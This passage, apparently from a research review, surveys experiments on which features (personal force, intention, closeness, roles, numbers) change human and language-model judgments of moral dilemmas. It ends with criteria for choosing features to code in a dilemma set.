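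Participants might instead have doubted that the push would work, as many did in the experiments by Shou and colleagues. Greene and colleagues therefore asked their own participants how likely Joe's plan was to turn out as described, better or worse. People who expected a worse result found the action less acceptable, but the effect of force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations.

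In a second experiment, 91 people judged a scenario in which a speedboat had to lose a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers in time. On the scale from 1 to 7, they rated pushing the passenger out at 2.28 by hand and 2.33 with an oar, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back at 3.3. These ratings are good evidence that force caused most of the contact effect in the 2006 study.

Personal force fits into the agency feature, since nobody can apply it without acting. Agency could then have three levels: the decision-maker lets the harm happen, causes it through some mechanism, or inflicts it with their own strength.

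### Force and intention together

In all four versions of *footbridge*, Joe uses the man as a means. Greene and colleagues next asked whether force still matters when the harm is a side effect. Each of 366 people judged one of four stories:

- In *loop*, Joe diverts the trolley onto a side track that curves back toward the five, and the body of a man on that track stops it.
- *Loop weight* is the same, except that a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley.
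- In *obstacle collide*, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and will knock a man off on the way.
- In *obstacle push*, Joe has to push the man out of his way to reach the switch.

Participants rated *obstacle push* as less acceptable than each of the others, which they rated about the same. Neither force alone nor using the man as a means without force made a detectable difference, but the two together did.

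The researchers then checked this pattern against the 2006 data by sorting its 19 dilemmas about actions into four groups. The mean ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Force lowered an action's ratings when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, force raised ratings slightly, but not significantly. Even without force, using someone as a means lowered ratings in these dilemmas (3.58 against 4.25, p = .02), though not in the loop stories. Only three dilemmas combined force with harm as a means, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Intention seems to matter more when the agent uses force, and may or may not matter otherwise.

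Wording probably explains part of the disagreement. Earlier studies, including *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (2007), had found *loop* less acceptable than *loop weight*. In that large web study, led by Marc Hauser, people's judgments fitted the doctrine of double effect and varied little with gender, age or education. Greene and colleagues point out that the earlier *loop* text called the man a "heavy object", while the *loop weight* text used the phrase for the weight behind him. Readers may have objected to the description of the man rather than to the plan.

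In 2022, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues published a replication of these experiments in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern cultural clusters. Personal force made actions less acceptable in all three clusters. The interaction between force and intention appeared clearly in the Western cluster, but the evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive and depended on which participants were excluded. The researchers found no strong link between a country's individualism or collectivism and its participants' judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people accepted the sacrifice more readily in *switch* than in *footbridge* in all 45 countries.

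Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) had found much the same in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, using 70,000 responses to three dilemmas. The pattern across dilemmas was universal, but its strength varied a lot from country to country. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, people in Eastern countries found the sacrifice significantly less acceptable overall than people in Western ones. The case for labeling whether a dilemma involves force therefore doesn't depend on data from American participants, though the case for treating force and intention as a special combination still partly does.

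### Four factors in one experiment

Most of these studies varied one or two things at a time. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, varied four, using 46 dilemmas revised from earlier sets. They thought revision was overdue because researchers had used the originals for years without validating them. In one original, the reader is an inspector who suspects that a nuclear plant is unsafe, and can save a city by pushing the plant's foreman into the fuel rods. Christensen and colleagues removed the suspicion because readers might sacrifice the foreman more easily if they blamed him for the accident. They also cut promises that nobody would find out, kept the versions of each story similar in length, and used only dilemmas about killing one person to save more.

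They defined the four factors as follows:

- **Personal force:** the protagonist carries out the harm herself (personal), or starts a process that causes the harm by its own dynamics (impersonal).
- **Benefit recipient:** the action saves the protagonist's own life along with others, or only other people.
- **Evitability:** the victim would have lived if the protagonist had done nothing, or would have died anyway.
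- **Intentionality:** the victim's death is a means of saving the others (instrumental), or a side effect (accidental).

Who benefits and whether the death was avoidable are not among the eight features, though both turned out to matter.

Deciding whether a death is a means can be surprisingly hard. In *obstacle push*, Joe needs to push the man but doesn't need him to be hurt, and would reach the switch just as well if the man landed on a mattress. Greene and colleagues counted the harm as a means, while acknowledging that one could argue otherwise. One could even argue that in *footbridge* Joe needs only the man's body, not his death. To make such decisions less arbitrary, Christensen and colleagues split the causal chain into five steps:

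1. What does the protagonist do?
2. What does she intend by doing it?
3. Does her action kill the victim directly, or does it set off an independent mechanism that does?
4. How does the victim die?
5. Does the victim's death save the others, or does something else?

In their *Burning Building* dilemma, the protagonist uses a person's body to break through burning debris. The fire kills the victim, and the body directly clears the way for the others to escape, so the harm is a means of saving them. In *Iceberg*, she pushes open an emergency hatch to let oxygen into the upper part of a boat. The hatch falls on someone's head and kills them, but the oxygen saves the others, so the harm is a side effect.

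The fifth step is the most useful for labeling because it depends on events in the story instead of a character's state of mind. It would classify *obstacle push* as a side effect case, since the switch saves the five. Two careful research teams could therefore give the same story opposite labels, and the strongest result in the loop and obstacle experiment depends on that story.

"Accidental" is a poor name for the side-effect level, because the doctrine of double effect concerns harm that the agent foresees. Christensen and colleagues at one point describe such harm as unforeseen. To check whether stating the side effect mattered, they gave about half of the participants a final question that stated it, for example that activating an emergency system would leave an injured person without air. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other participants' answers (p = .69).

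The participants were 43 Spanish-speaking students with an average age of about 21. Each read all 46 dilemmas in random order and rated whether they would carry out the action on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it"). All four factors had a significant effect on their answers.

| Factor | More willing | Less willing | Effect size (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal force | impersonal: 4.72 | personal: 4.07 | 0.75 |
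| Evitability | would die anyway: 4.63 | would have lived: 4.15 | 0.79 |
| Intentionality | side effect: 4.55 | means: 4.24 | 0.49 |
| Benefit recipient | self and others: 4.51 | others only: 4.28 | 0.31 |

Christensen and colleagues treat an r of 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. The reported r values are high because participants' answers shifted consistently, even though the largest difference is only about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale.

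Five of the six possible pairs of factors also interacted. Three of the interactions involve intention:

- In personal dilemmas, participants were less willing to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect (3.81 against 4.33). In impersonal dilemmas the difference was too small to be reliable (4.66 against 4.77).
- Intention mattered when the victim would otherwise have lived (3.89 for means, 4.41 for side effects), but not when the victim would have died anyway (4.58 against 4.69).
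- When only other people benefited, participants were much less willing to use a death as a means (3.87 against 4.68). When their own life was also at stake, the difference leaned the other way (4.60 against 4.42), although it didn't survive a correction for multiple tests.

The remaining interactions both involve personal force. In impersonal dilemmas, participants were more willing to kill when it would save their own life (4.94 against 4.49), but in personal ones they were not (4.08 against 4.06). Participants were also more willing to kill a victim who would die anyway in both kinds of dilemma, but the increase was larger in impersonal ones.

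The interaction between force and intention is the most convincing of the five, because Greene and colleagues found it with different stories and a different definition of force. The other four need more support because each of the 16 combinations of levels had fewer than three dilemmas on average, so a peculiarity of one story could change the result for a whole combination.

Emotion may account for some of these effects. Before the main experiment, 62 other students rated how emotionally arousing each dilemma was, without having to decide anything. The second group was less willing to act in the more arousing dilemmas, and the ratings explained 34% of the variation between dilemmas in that group's willingness to act. Personal dilemmas were more arousing than impersonal ones, so a set with more of them will also tend to be more arousing.

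### What "personal" means

Christensen and colleagues criticize how the definition of "personal" has changed. In Greene's early work, a dilemma was personal if the action caused serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto them. Greene and others later redefined the term in terms of muscular force. Christensen and colleagues suspect they did this to preserve the interpretation that personal dilemmas trigger an emotional refusal to harm, while impersonal ones invite calculation. If researchers revise "personal" until it matches the dilemmas in which people refuse to harm, the argument becomes circular, because being personal can no longer explain the refusal.

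When McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the early results without the poorly constructed dilemmas, the key pattern in reaction times disappeared. Greene (2009) accepted that they had overturned his interpretation of those reaction times, but replied that his broader theory, in which emotional and deliberative processes compete, does not depend on the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas. Christensen and colleagues' data do not support the theory, since their participants were no faster to refuse to kill than to agree to it.

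The charge of circularity doesn't undermine the effect of muscular force, because Greene and colleagues tested the new definition on new participants, with stories that could have proved it wrong, such as the one about the pole. The effect was later replicated across 45 countries. Adjusting a definition to fit old data is acceptable if the definition then predicts new data.

The more lasting problem is that studies use "personal" for different properties. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, describe a doctor with one dose of a drug, which could cure one very sick patient or, if she splits it, five patients at an earlier stage of the disease. They count splitting the dose as personal because she withholds the drug from the first patient herself. It would be impersonal if she typed a command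 that made a computerized drip redirect the drug. Neither version involves personal force under Greene's later definition, because she doesn't use muscular force on anyone. Anyone using "personal" as a label has to say which definition they mean.

Ludwig and colleagues also measured something that a simple count of refusals misses. Someone might refuse to harm because they object to harming, or because they don't think the result is worth it. To separate these motives, researchers give participants matched dilemmas. In one, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by hitting an old woman. In its partner, the driver can avoid them only by hitting a group of children, so swerving would be worse by either standard. From how often people reject the harm, researchers calculate two numbers:

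U = (rejections when harm makes things worse) − (rejections when harm makes things better)

D = (rejections when harm makes things better) ÷ (1 − U)

U estimates the inclination to choose the best outcome, and D the inclination to avoid harming. If someone rejects 90% of the harms that make things worse and 50% of those that make things better, U is 0.4 and D is about 0.83. Three experiments suggested that using harm as a means and making the harm personal each raise D and lower U. The usual measure, the share of harms that people accept, didn't reveal these separate effects. A set of dilemmas in which the harm always produces the better outcome can't reveal them either.

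### Closeness to the victim

The victims in the dilemmas so far have been strangers. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, replaced them with people the participant knows. They divided 240 students into eight groups, four of which read versions that differed in who would be sacrificed. After each dilemma, participants answered both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?"

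| Potential victim | Acceptable to sacrifice them | Would sacrifice them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent, sibling or child | 38% | 30% |
| Cousin, uncle or similar | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend | 43% | 49% |
| Stranger | 50% | 58% |

With each step away from close family, the odds of calling the sacrifice acceptable rose by a factor of 1.17, and the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.49. (The paper's captions attribute these figures to the number of people saved, but the version labels and the reported odds ratios show that they belong to closeness.) Closeness therefore affected what people said they would do more than what they considered acceptable. Participants were willing to make sacrifices they judged unacceptable when strangers were involved, and unwilling to make sacrifices they judged acceptable when close family was involved. The other four groups read versions with different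 numbers of people to save, and larger numbers raised the odds by a factor of 1.19 for both questions.

*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that closeness had a clear effect on choices (β = 1.11) and practically none on judgments (β = 0.01), an even sharper contrast. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody knows how well such choices predict real ones. But the effect of relationship evidently depends on the question that follows the dilemma, so researchers using a set that mixes "Is it acceptable?" with "Would you?" could mistake a difference in wording for a difference between friends and strangers.

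Sacrificing a brother is more painful than sacrificing a stranger, and the relationship also brings agent-relative responsibilities, which people have because of who they are to someone (Lee and Holyoak, 2020). *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) tested whether observers take such duties into account. Participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, presumably because people owe strangers less. But when someone chose between the two, participants thought worse of them for helping the stranger than for helping the relative. Participants also judged neglecting a stranger less harshly than neglecting a relative.

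Closeness can therefore make the same act of help look better or worse, depending on whether a relative goes without help as a result. A relationship label should cover everyone with something at stake, not just the person at risk of harm. In the second nurse story, the patient is the nurse's brother, and it matters that the colleague who begs her to stay silent is not family.

### Relationships that differ in more than closeness

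A boss and an employee expect different things of each other than two roommates do, though they may be no closer. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked 423 Americans how far each of 20 relationships should involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating, on a scale from −100 to 100. Boss and employee averaged 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care. Roommates averaged 87 for reciprocity and −4 for hierarchy. Romantic partners averaged at least 85 on everything except hierarchy.

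Another 1,320 people then judged how wrong 12 everyday actions would be within one of ten relationships. The actions included walking away from someone who is crying and refusing a reasonable order. The first group's expectations predicted these judgments. Those expectations alone explained 30% of the variation, compared with 8% for how unusual participants thought each action was. This suggests that people weren't simply condemning actions they found unusual.

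Earp and colleagues compared these expectations with three simpler measures, which were genetic relatedness, social closeness, and how much the two people affect each other's lives. A model with the expectations explained 69% of the variation in average judgments, while a model with any one of the simpler measures explained 44%. None of the three simpler measures was a significant predictor, so other variables in the model presumably accounted for most of that 44%.

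This is compatible with the clear effect of closeness that Tassy and colleagues found, because they asked about killing. What people owe each other there is mostly care, and people expect more care from family than from strangers. Earp and colleagues also asked about disobedience, unfairness and refusing sex, for which closeness is a much worse guide. Their comparison also put closeness at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had one value for each of only ten relationships, while the expectations had four. Even so, differences in expected reciprocity didn't predict differences in how people judged violations of it. Earp and colleagues suggest that they had mixed two kinds of reciprocity, keeping accounts with a business partner and responding to the needs of a friend.

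Closeness doesn't always make bad treatment seem worse. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a cross-cultural study, notes that people allow their parents to make cruel remarks about their weight but regard the same remarks from colleagues as taboo. A scale from stranger to family is reasonable for dilemmas about physical danger, but it would miss much of what people respond to in dilemmas about orders, favors or insults.

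### A doctor, a stranger and a brother

Some relationships combine closeness with a role. Earp and colleagues contrast a mother who fails to feed her child with a restaurant owner who fails to feed a hungry person who can't pay. People would blame the mother far more, but the comparison doesn't show whether that is because she is the child's closest relative, because she is responsible for feeding the child, or both.

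Relationships and roles are easier to separate in an example with a doctor. Suppose she is about to leave for her daughter's school play when a patient on her ward develops stomach pain. It is probably indigestion but could be a burst appendix, and examining the patient would make her miss the play. The patient might be a stranger or her brother. Now suppose she is not a doctor, and the person next to her on a train has the same pain. Taking him to a hospital would make her miss the play.

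| | The sick person is a stranger | The sick person is her brother |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She is the doctor on duty | role obligation only | role obligation and family tie |
| She is a train passenger | neither | family tie only |

Most people would probably forgive the passenger for only alerting the conductor and then going to the play if the sick man is a stranger. They would be less forgiving if he is her brother, or if she is the doctor on duty. A role and a family tie can each turn an excusable omission into a serious failure, but a role can be handed to someone else. If a colleague took over the doctor's shift, the duty to examine the sick man would pass to the colleague, whereas her relationship to a brother would not change.

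In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgement of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people distinguish less between causing harm and letting it happen when an agent's role makes them responsible for the victim. The act–omission effect that Cushman and colleagues measured with bystanders may therefore be smaller for doctors, parents and lifeguards.

In a dilemma about a doctor, changing "a patient" to "her brother" may also change the obligations of her role. Many hospitals discourage doctors from treating relatives, so her duty might now be to find a colleague to examine him. A writer who wants to vary only the closeness of the relationship would have to state that she is the only doctor available.

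Family ties and professional duties can also conflict. If the doctor has one free bed and a stranger needs it slightly more than her brother does, her role requires her to be impartial, while the family tie is a reason to choose her brother. In the last study by McManus and colleagues, when a person's job required impartiality, participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative, the reverse of their usual preference. The labels "family" and "professional duty" fit both this case and the one where the doctor's only patient is her brother, but her role gives her another reason to help him when he is her only patient and a reason not to favor him when a stranger also needs the bed.

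## Whether the same features change language models' answers

The evidence for the eight features comes from studies of people, and language models may respond to different things. Some overlap is likely, since models learn from text that people wrote. But companies then train them further to give answers that raters approve of or that follow written rules, which could strengthen some human tendencies and erase others. Experiments show that stakes, numbers and relationships do change models' answers, though the size of the effect depends on the model and the wording of the question.

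### Reporting a stranger or a brother

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied two features together. Someone witnesses a crime, and the researchers changed how serious it was and how close the witness was to the offender. Each feature had four levels:

| Level | Severity: assault | Severity: fraud | Closeness to the offender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a shove in a hallway | $20 on an expense claim | stranger |
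| 2 | one blow that leaves a bruise | $200 | acquaintance |
| 3 | repeated punches, visible injuries | $2,000 | friend |
| 4 | a beating that breaks bones | $20,000 | family |

Burglary was the third type of crime. For each of the 16 combinations of levels, the researchers wrote 27 versions with different crimes and wordings. They paired each version with each of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it? That made 1,296 prompts, and models had to answer yes or no with a reason. Closeness here means closeness to the offender, not to the victim of the crime, but the offender is the person a report would harm.

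The six models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 30B, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Several were old when the study appeared in April 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, o3-mini from January 2025, and the newest of the six from August 2025.

On every question, all six models favored reporting more often when the crime was worse and less often when the offender was closer to the witness. The size of the effect differed greatly between questions. When asked what is right, each model had a median reporting rate above 90% across the 16 combinations. When asked what people do, the models reported only around 50% of the time on average, and the rate varied widely with severity and closeness. The models' answers about what they would do themselves resembled their answers about what is right. In one case, a witness finds their best friend burgling a house. o3-mini answered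 that reporting the friend is right, but that loyalty stops people from doing it.

The researchers conclude that models can represent the pull of loyalty but give it little weight in their own decisions. They may be right, but the dilemma is a poor test of this because reporting a beating that breaks bones is an easy choice. If a model answers yes almost every time, closeness can make little difference. The researchers themselves note that people expect witnesses to report crimes. They also always asked about reporting and never about staying silent, so a model's general tendency to say yes would look like a preference for reporting.

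It is also unclear how accurate the models' predictions about people are. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and their answers ranked the cases in much the same order as the models' answers did (an average correlation of 0.94). The researchers used this agreement to check the models' predictions of what people *do*, but the annotators had judged whether each crime *should* be reported.

The gap between the two questions also varies between language models. The researchers ran the same test on four versions of OLMo, an open model, which differed in size and in the last stage of training. Two versions answered that people report in 11% and 13% of cases, and the other two in 75% and 78%. The version that answered 75% judged reporting to be right less often, in 58% of cases.

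### Features built into a template

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project that tried to control features while a model wrote the dilemmas. Its dataset, OffTheRails, varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent causes the harm by acting or fails to prevent it, and whether the harm would have happened anyway.

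The researchers made the test items in three stages. They began with a causal template, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. If the harm is a means, the action causes the harm, which leads to the good outcome. If the harm is a side effect, the action causes the harm and the good outcome separately. If the harm is inevitable, an extra arrow connects it to an outside cause. In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote a short text for each part of the diagram, and in the third, the researchers combined these texts into stories. Each scenario has eight versions (2 × 2 × 2), so 50 scenarios gave 400 test items. GPT-4 often confused means with side effects when it wrote both at once, so the researchers requested them separately and supervised that step.

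In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily close a space that residents love. In the inevitable version, the city has ordered construction there anyway. In the omission version, Noor's colleague renovates the park, and Noor doesn't stop her.

The first attempt, *Off The Rails* (Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, 2023), did not control how severe the harm was, so one story involved demolishing a historical building and another killing a child. Greater severity strongly lowered people's ratings of whether the action was permissible (a coefficient of −0.57), while none of the three features the study was designed to test had a clear effect. Avoidability had a clear effect only after the researchers adjusted for how good and bad the outcomes were.

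For the 2024 study, the researchers therefore had 80 people rate the harms and benefits, and kept only mild ones. Another 100 people rated how permissible the conduct was in ten of the 50 scenarios and whether the agent intended the harm. The table shows how each feature changed their average ratings.

| Comparison | Permissible | Harm intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| means instead of side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
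| avoidable instead of inevitable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| acting instead of failing to prevent | +0.08 | +0.03 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated the same scenarios and also gave lower permissibility ratings when the harm was a means to an end or was avoidable. Their ratings did not clearly differ between harm caused by acting and harm caused by failing to prevent it.

The effects in people are small. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of acting, but their interval for permissibility (0.02 to 0.15) excludes zero, which would mean that people judged acting slightly more leniently than failing to act, the opposite of the expected effect. The omission stories add a second person who does the harm, so they differ from the others in more than the missing action. The label "means" is also doubtful in Noor's case. The residents' disappointment doesn't help the building work improve the park,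 so the fifth step of Christensen and colleagues' method would classify the harm as a side effect. Weak effects may therefore come from stories that don't vary the feature as intended, rather than from readers who don't care about it.

### Numbers and the pull of inaction

The number of lives has much larger effects. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put such cases to four models and found that they mostly leaned the same way as people but made more uncompromising choices. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models from 2023 and 2024, giving each between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios.

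The scenarios combine characteristics at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. For group size, the estimate is how much more often the model spares the larger group than the smaller one. A value of 0.6 means a difference of 60 percentage points, such as 80% against 20%. People score between 0.6 and 0.7. GPT-4 scored above 0.9, o1-mini about 1.0, and most of the GPT-4o family 0.7. But Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.3 and two small Gemma 2 models scored −0.4, which means they spared the smaller group more often.

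The effects of other characteristics varied even more between models. People slightly favor pedestrians over passengers (0.1). An early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), and a later version favored pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). A feature that affects one model's answers may therefore shift another's in the opposite direction.

Models look more extreme than people partly because the human figure averages over many people who disagree with each other, whereas a model is more like a single respondent. One person who always saves the larger group would also score 1.0. Caution is also needed because Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, examined Moral Machine results and found that changes to the prompt can alter how closely models match people.

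Language models' answers also differ between the switch and the footbridge. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put each dilemma to two models 1,000 times. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never advised pushing the man. For o1-mini the figures were 99.2% and 40.1%, although it refused to answer a third of the footbridge requests. Both drops are larger than the one Shou and colleagues found in people (55% to 24%). But both dilemmas are so famous that the models' training data almost certainly includes many discussions of them, so the answers may reflect those discussions rather than a response to force or intention.

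Less familiar dilemmas are better for testing whether models distinguish acts from omissions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used realistic ones in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In the moral dilemmas, models usually endorsed doing nothing over acting, and this omission bias was stronger than people's.

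A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. Cheung and colleagues also report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was rephrased so that "no" meant the opposite choice. People didn't share this bias. A model that leans toward "no" will seem to prefer inaction if a researcher asks whether the nurse should report her colleague, but will seem to favor reporting if the question is whether she should keep quiet. To measure the effect of agency, a set of dilemmas has to include both phrasings.

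This doesn't contradict the null result for agency in OffTheRails. In that study, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated what another person had already done or failed to do, on a scale without a "yes" or "no". Cheung and colleagues had models advise on a decision or make one as if they were a participant. Tassy and colleagues found a similar difference between people's choices and their judgments.

### How large the effects are beside irrelevant changes

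A feature's effect on a model's verdicts means little if changing morally irrelevant details has an equally large effect. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how often verdicts change when the moral content stays the same. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B to choose among five verdicts about who was at fault in each of 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit.

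| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| nothing (disagreement across three runs) | 8.3% |
| a minor detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| the narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| no fixed verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

The system prompt is a separate block of instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation. Moving the instructions there changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, even though it added nothing to the story. Swapping the weather or the time of day changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt again. So researchers comparing two levels of a feature need to keep the narration and instructions the same, while differences in scenery matter much less.

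The kind of irrelevant detail also matters. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story before each dilemma, such as one about a leisurely breakfast or a smelly drunk grabbing someone's sleeve at a station. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three to four billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns).

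In 680 ambiguous dilemmas, an unpleasant story changed the probability that GPT-4.1 would choose a given action by an average of 11.4 percentage points. The probability rose in some dilemmas and fell in others, so the average across all of them went only from 68.3% to 66.4%. Such shifts could easily mislead someone who compares two individual dilemmas. They distort a comparison of hundreds of dilemmas at each level much less, provided that the irrelevant material is spread evenly between the levels.

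The shifts don't always cancel out. When GPT-4.1 judged other people's conduct in 500 everyday situations, an unpleasant story in the system prompt raised the average probability that it would call the conduct wrong from 55% to 87%. A neutral story raised it only to 61%. The 32-point rise is about as large as the gap between people's answers to the switch and footbridge dilemmas. If a model writes gloomier openings for dilemmas about family than for dilemmas about strangers, a researcher could mistake the effect of gloom for an effect of closeness.

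Small models' answers can be even less consistent. Llama 3.2 3B chose the clearly right action in 96% of easy cases with no added story, but in only 66% after an unpleasant story. Neutral stories alone lowered the figure to 75%, so most of the drop was not due to unpleasantness. GPT-4.1 stayed above 98% throughout.

By these standards, the effects of number in the Moral Machine are very large, and those in OffTheRails are so small that a careless change in wording could hide them. The effect of closeness on models' own decisions to report a crime is hard to classify as large or small, because the reporting rates start so close to 100%.

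### Newer models: noticing a feature and acting on it

Two studies from 2026 test whether language models notice what matters in a dilemma. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added the stories used by Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat history, and compared the new lists with the old ones by embedding similarity. The models' average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with an average of 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but had little effect on what those features were about.

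This is encouraging, but the bar is low, since it would be worrying if a list changed so much that it might as well describe another case. Identical lists can also lead to different decisions, because a model might list "the offender is her brother" both times but treat it as decisive only once.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that models can list more of the relevant points about a case than they mention when they analyze it freely. They used cases from *MoReBench*, for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote such lists themselves, they covered 89% and 88% of the philosophers' points, but their ordinary analyses of the same cases scored 71% and 68%. Zhu and Lazar argue that a good analysis doesn't have to include every relevant point, so the lower scores don't show that the models overlooked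 the points they left out.

The small models in their comparison did almost as well at writing lists. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points, yet its choices in easy cases dropped by 30 points after an unpleasant story. Being able to name the considerations evidently doesn't make a model's choices steady. To find out whether a feature affects those choices, researchers have to vary it and see whether they change.

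### Can a feature that leaves models unmoved be dropped?

Every feature in a set takes work, because it needs rules, labels and enough dilemmas at each level. If a model reports offenders just as often whether they are strangers or brothers, one might drop relationship from the set, since the model's totals would be the same without it, and work on features that do change answers.

A researcher can learn whether closeness changes a model's answers only from a set of dilemmas that varies the relationship. Suppose that in every dilemma about reporting a colleague, the nurse barely knows her, and the model chooses to report the colleague 97% of the time. This doesn't show what the model would choose if the colleague were the nurse's sister. If the rate is also 97% in a second group of dilemmas about sisters, the researcher has learned something important about the model's values, because people's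 choices depend heavily on closeness. Someone who asks such a model for advice about her sister may get an answer that ignores what she cares about most, though others may welcome the result as impartiality.

A null result also needs enough dilemmas behind it. Say the model reports the colleague in 97 of 100 dilemmas when she is a near-stranger and in 95 of 100 when she is a sister. The standard error of the difference is

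√(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 100 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. The data are compatible with no difference at all and with a drop of about seven points. Harder dilemmas, in which the model reports only half the time, would leave more room for closeness to show an effect in either direction.

Even a well-supported null result applies only to the models tested. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's tests, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favored sparing people who obeyed the law (0.7), but later versions of GPT-3.5 showed almost no preference (about 0). A researcher who dropped this feature after testing those later versions would have missed its effect on GPT-4 (0.6) and GPT-4o (0.8).

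The objection is more persuasive as an argument about how much effort to spend. If several recent models ignore a feature in difficult dilemmas, even when the question is phrased both ways, testing two levels of that feature in a modest number of dilemmas may be enough to detect whether a later model behaves differently. A list drawn from human psychology can also be too short for models, since it leaves out how the question is phrased, the point of view and where the instructions appear. These aren't moral features, so they don't belong in a dilemma's profile, but a researcher should record them and either keep them the same across levels or vary them equally within each level.

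## Choosing the features and writing the rules for coding them

A researcher could label hundreds of properties in a dilemma. The nurse's story, for example, has a drug, a ward, a plea and a warning on file. The researcher has to choose which properties to include before writing a codebook (the rules by which a human or a model assigns levels).

### Four tests for a feature

A feature belongs in the codebook if changing it both changes people's judgments and ought to, a reader can find it in the text, and it isn't another feature under a different name.

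Evidence that a feature affects judgments is not enough to justify including it. The unpleasant stories that Shaw and colleagues added made GPT-4.1 much more likely to condemn people, but a smelly drunk at a station has no bearing on whether somebody else acted wrongly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar loosely define morally relevant features as aspects of a situation that reasonably ought to bear on what to do, which excludes the drunk. But relevance alone doesn't narrow the choice sufficiently, because one can argue that almost any detail is relevant (the nurse's years of service, the staffing on the ward), and no set of dilemmas can vary them all.

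The third test is that two people who read only the dilemma should be able to agree on the label. This excludes features that matter but rarely appear in a short text, such as whether the decision-maker is generally a decent person. Intention would often fail this test if labelers had to guess at motives, but it passes because they can judge it from events in the story, using the causal chain from Christensen and colleagues.

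Some of the eight features do better on these tests than others. Number affected does best, because the experimental evidence is clear and the number is easy to count. Reversibility does worst on both evidence and distinctness, and is included mainly for its ethical relevance.

### How far ratings of features overlap

Distinctness is the one criterion that researchers can check by having people rate many stories on many features. *A Brief Assessment Tool for Investigating Facets of Moral Judgment* (2018) describes how Knutson and colleagues did this in 2010. They started with 758 memories of moral events from 100 Californian adults, condensed them into 312 vignettes of about 43 words, and had 30 people rate each vignette on 13 features. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, reduced ten of these features to three factors, which the researchers called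 norm violation, social affect and intention.

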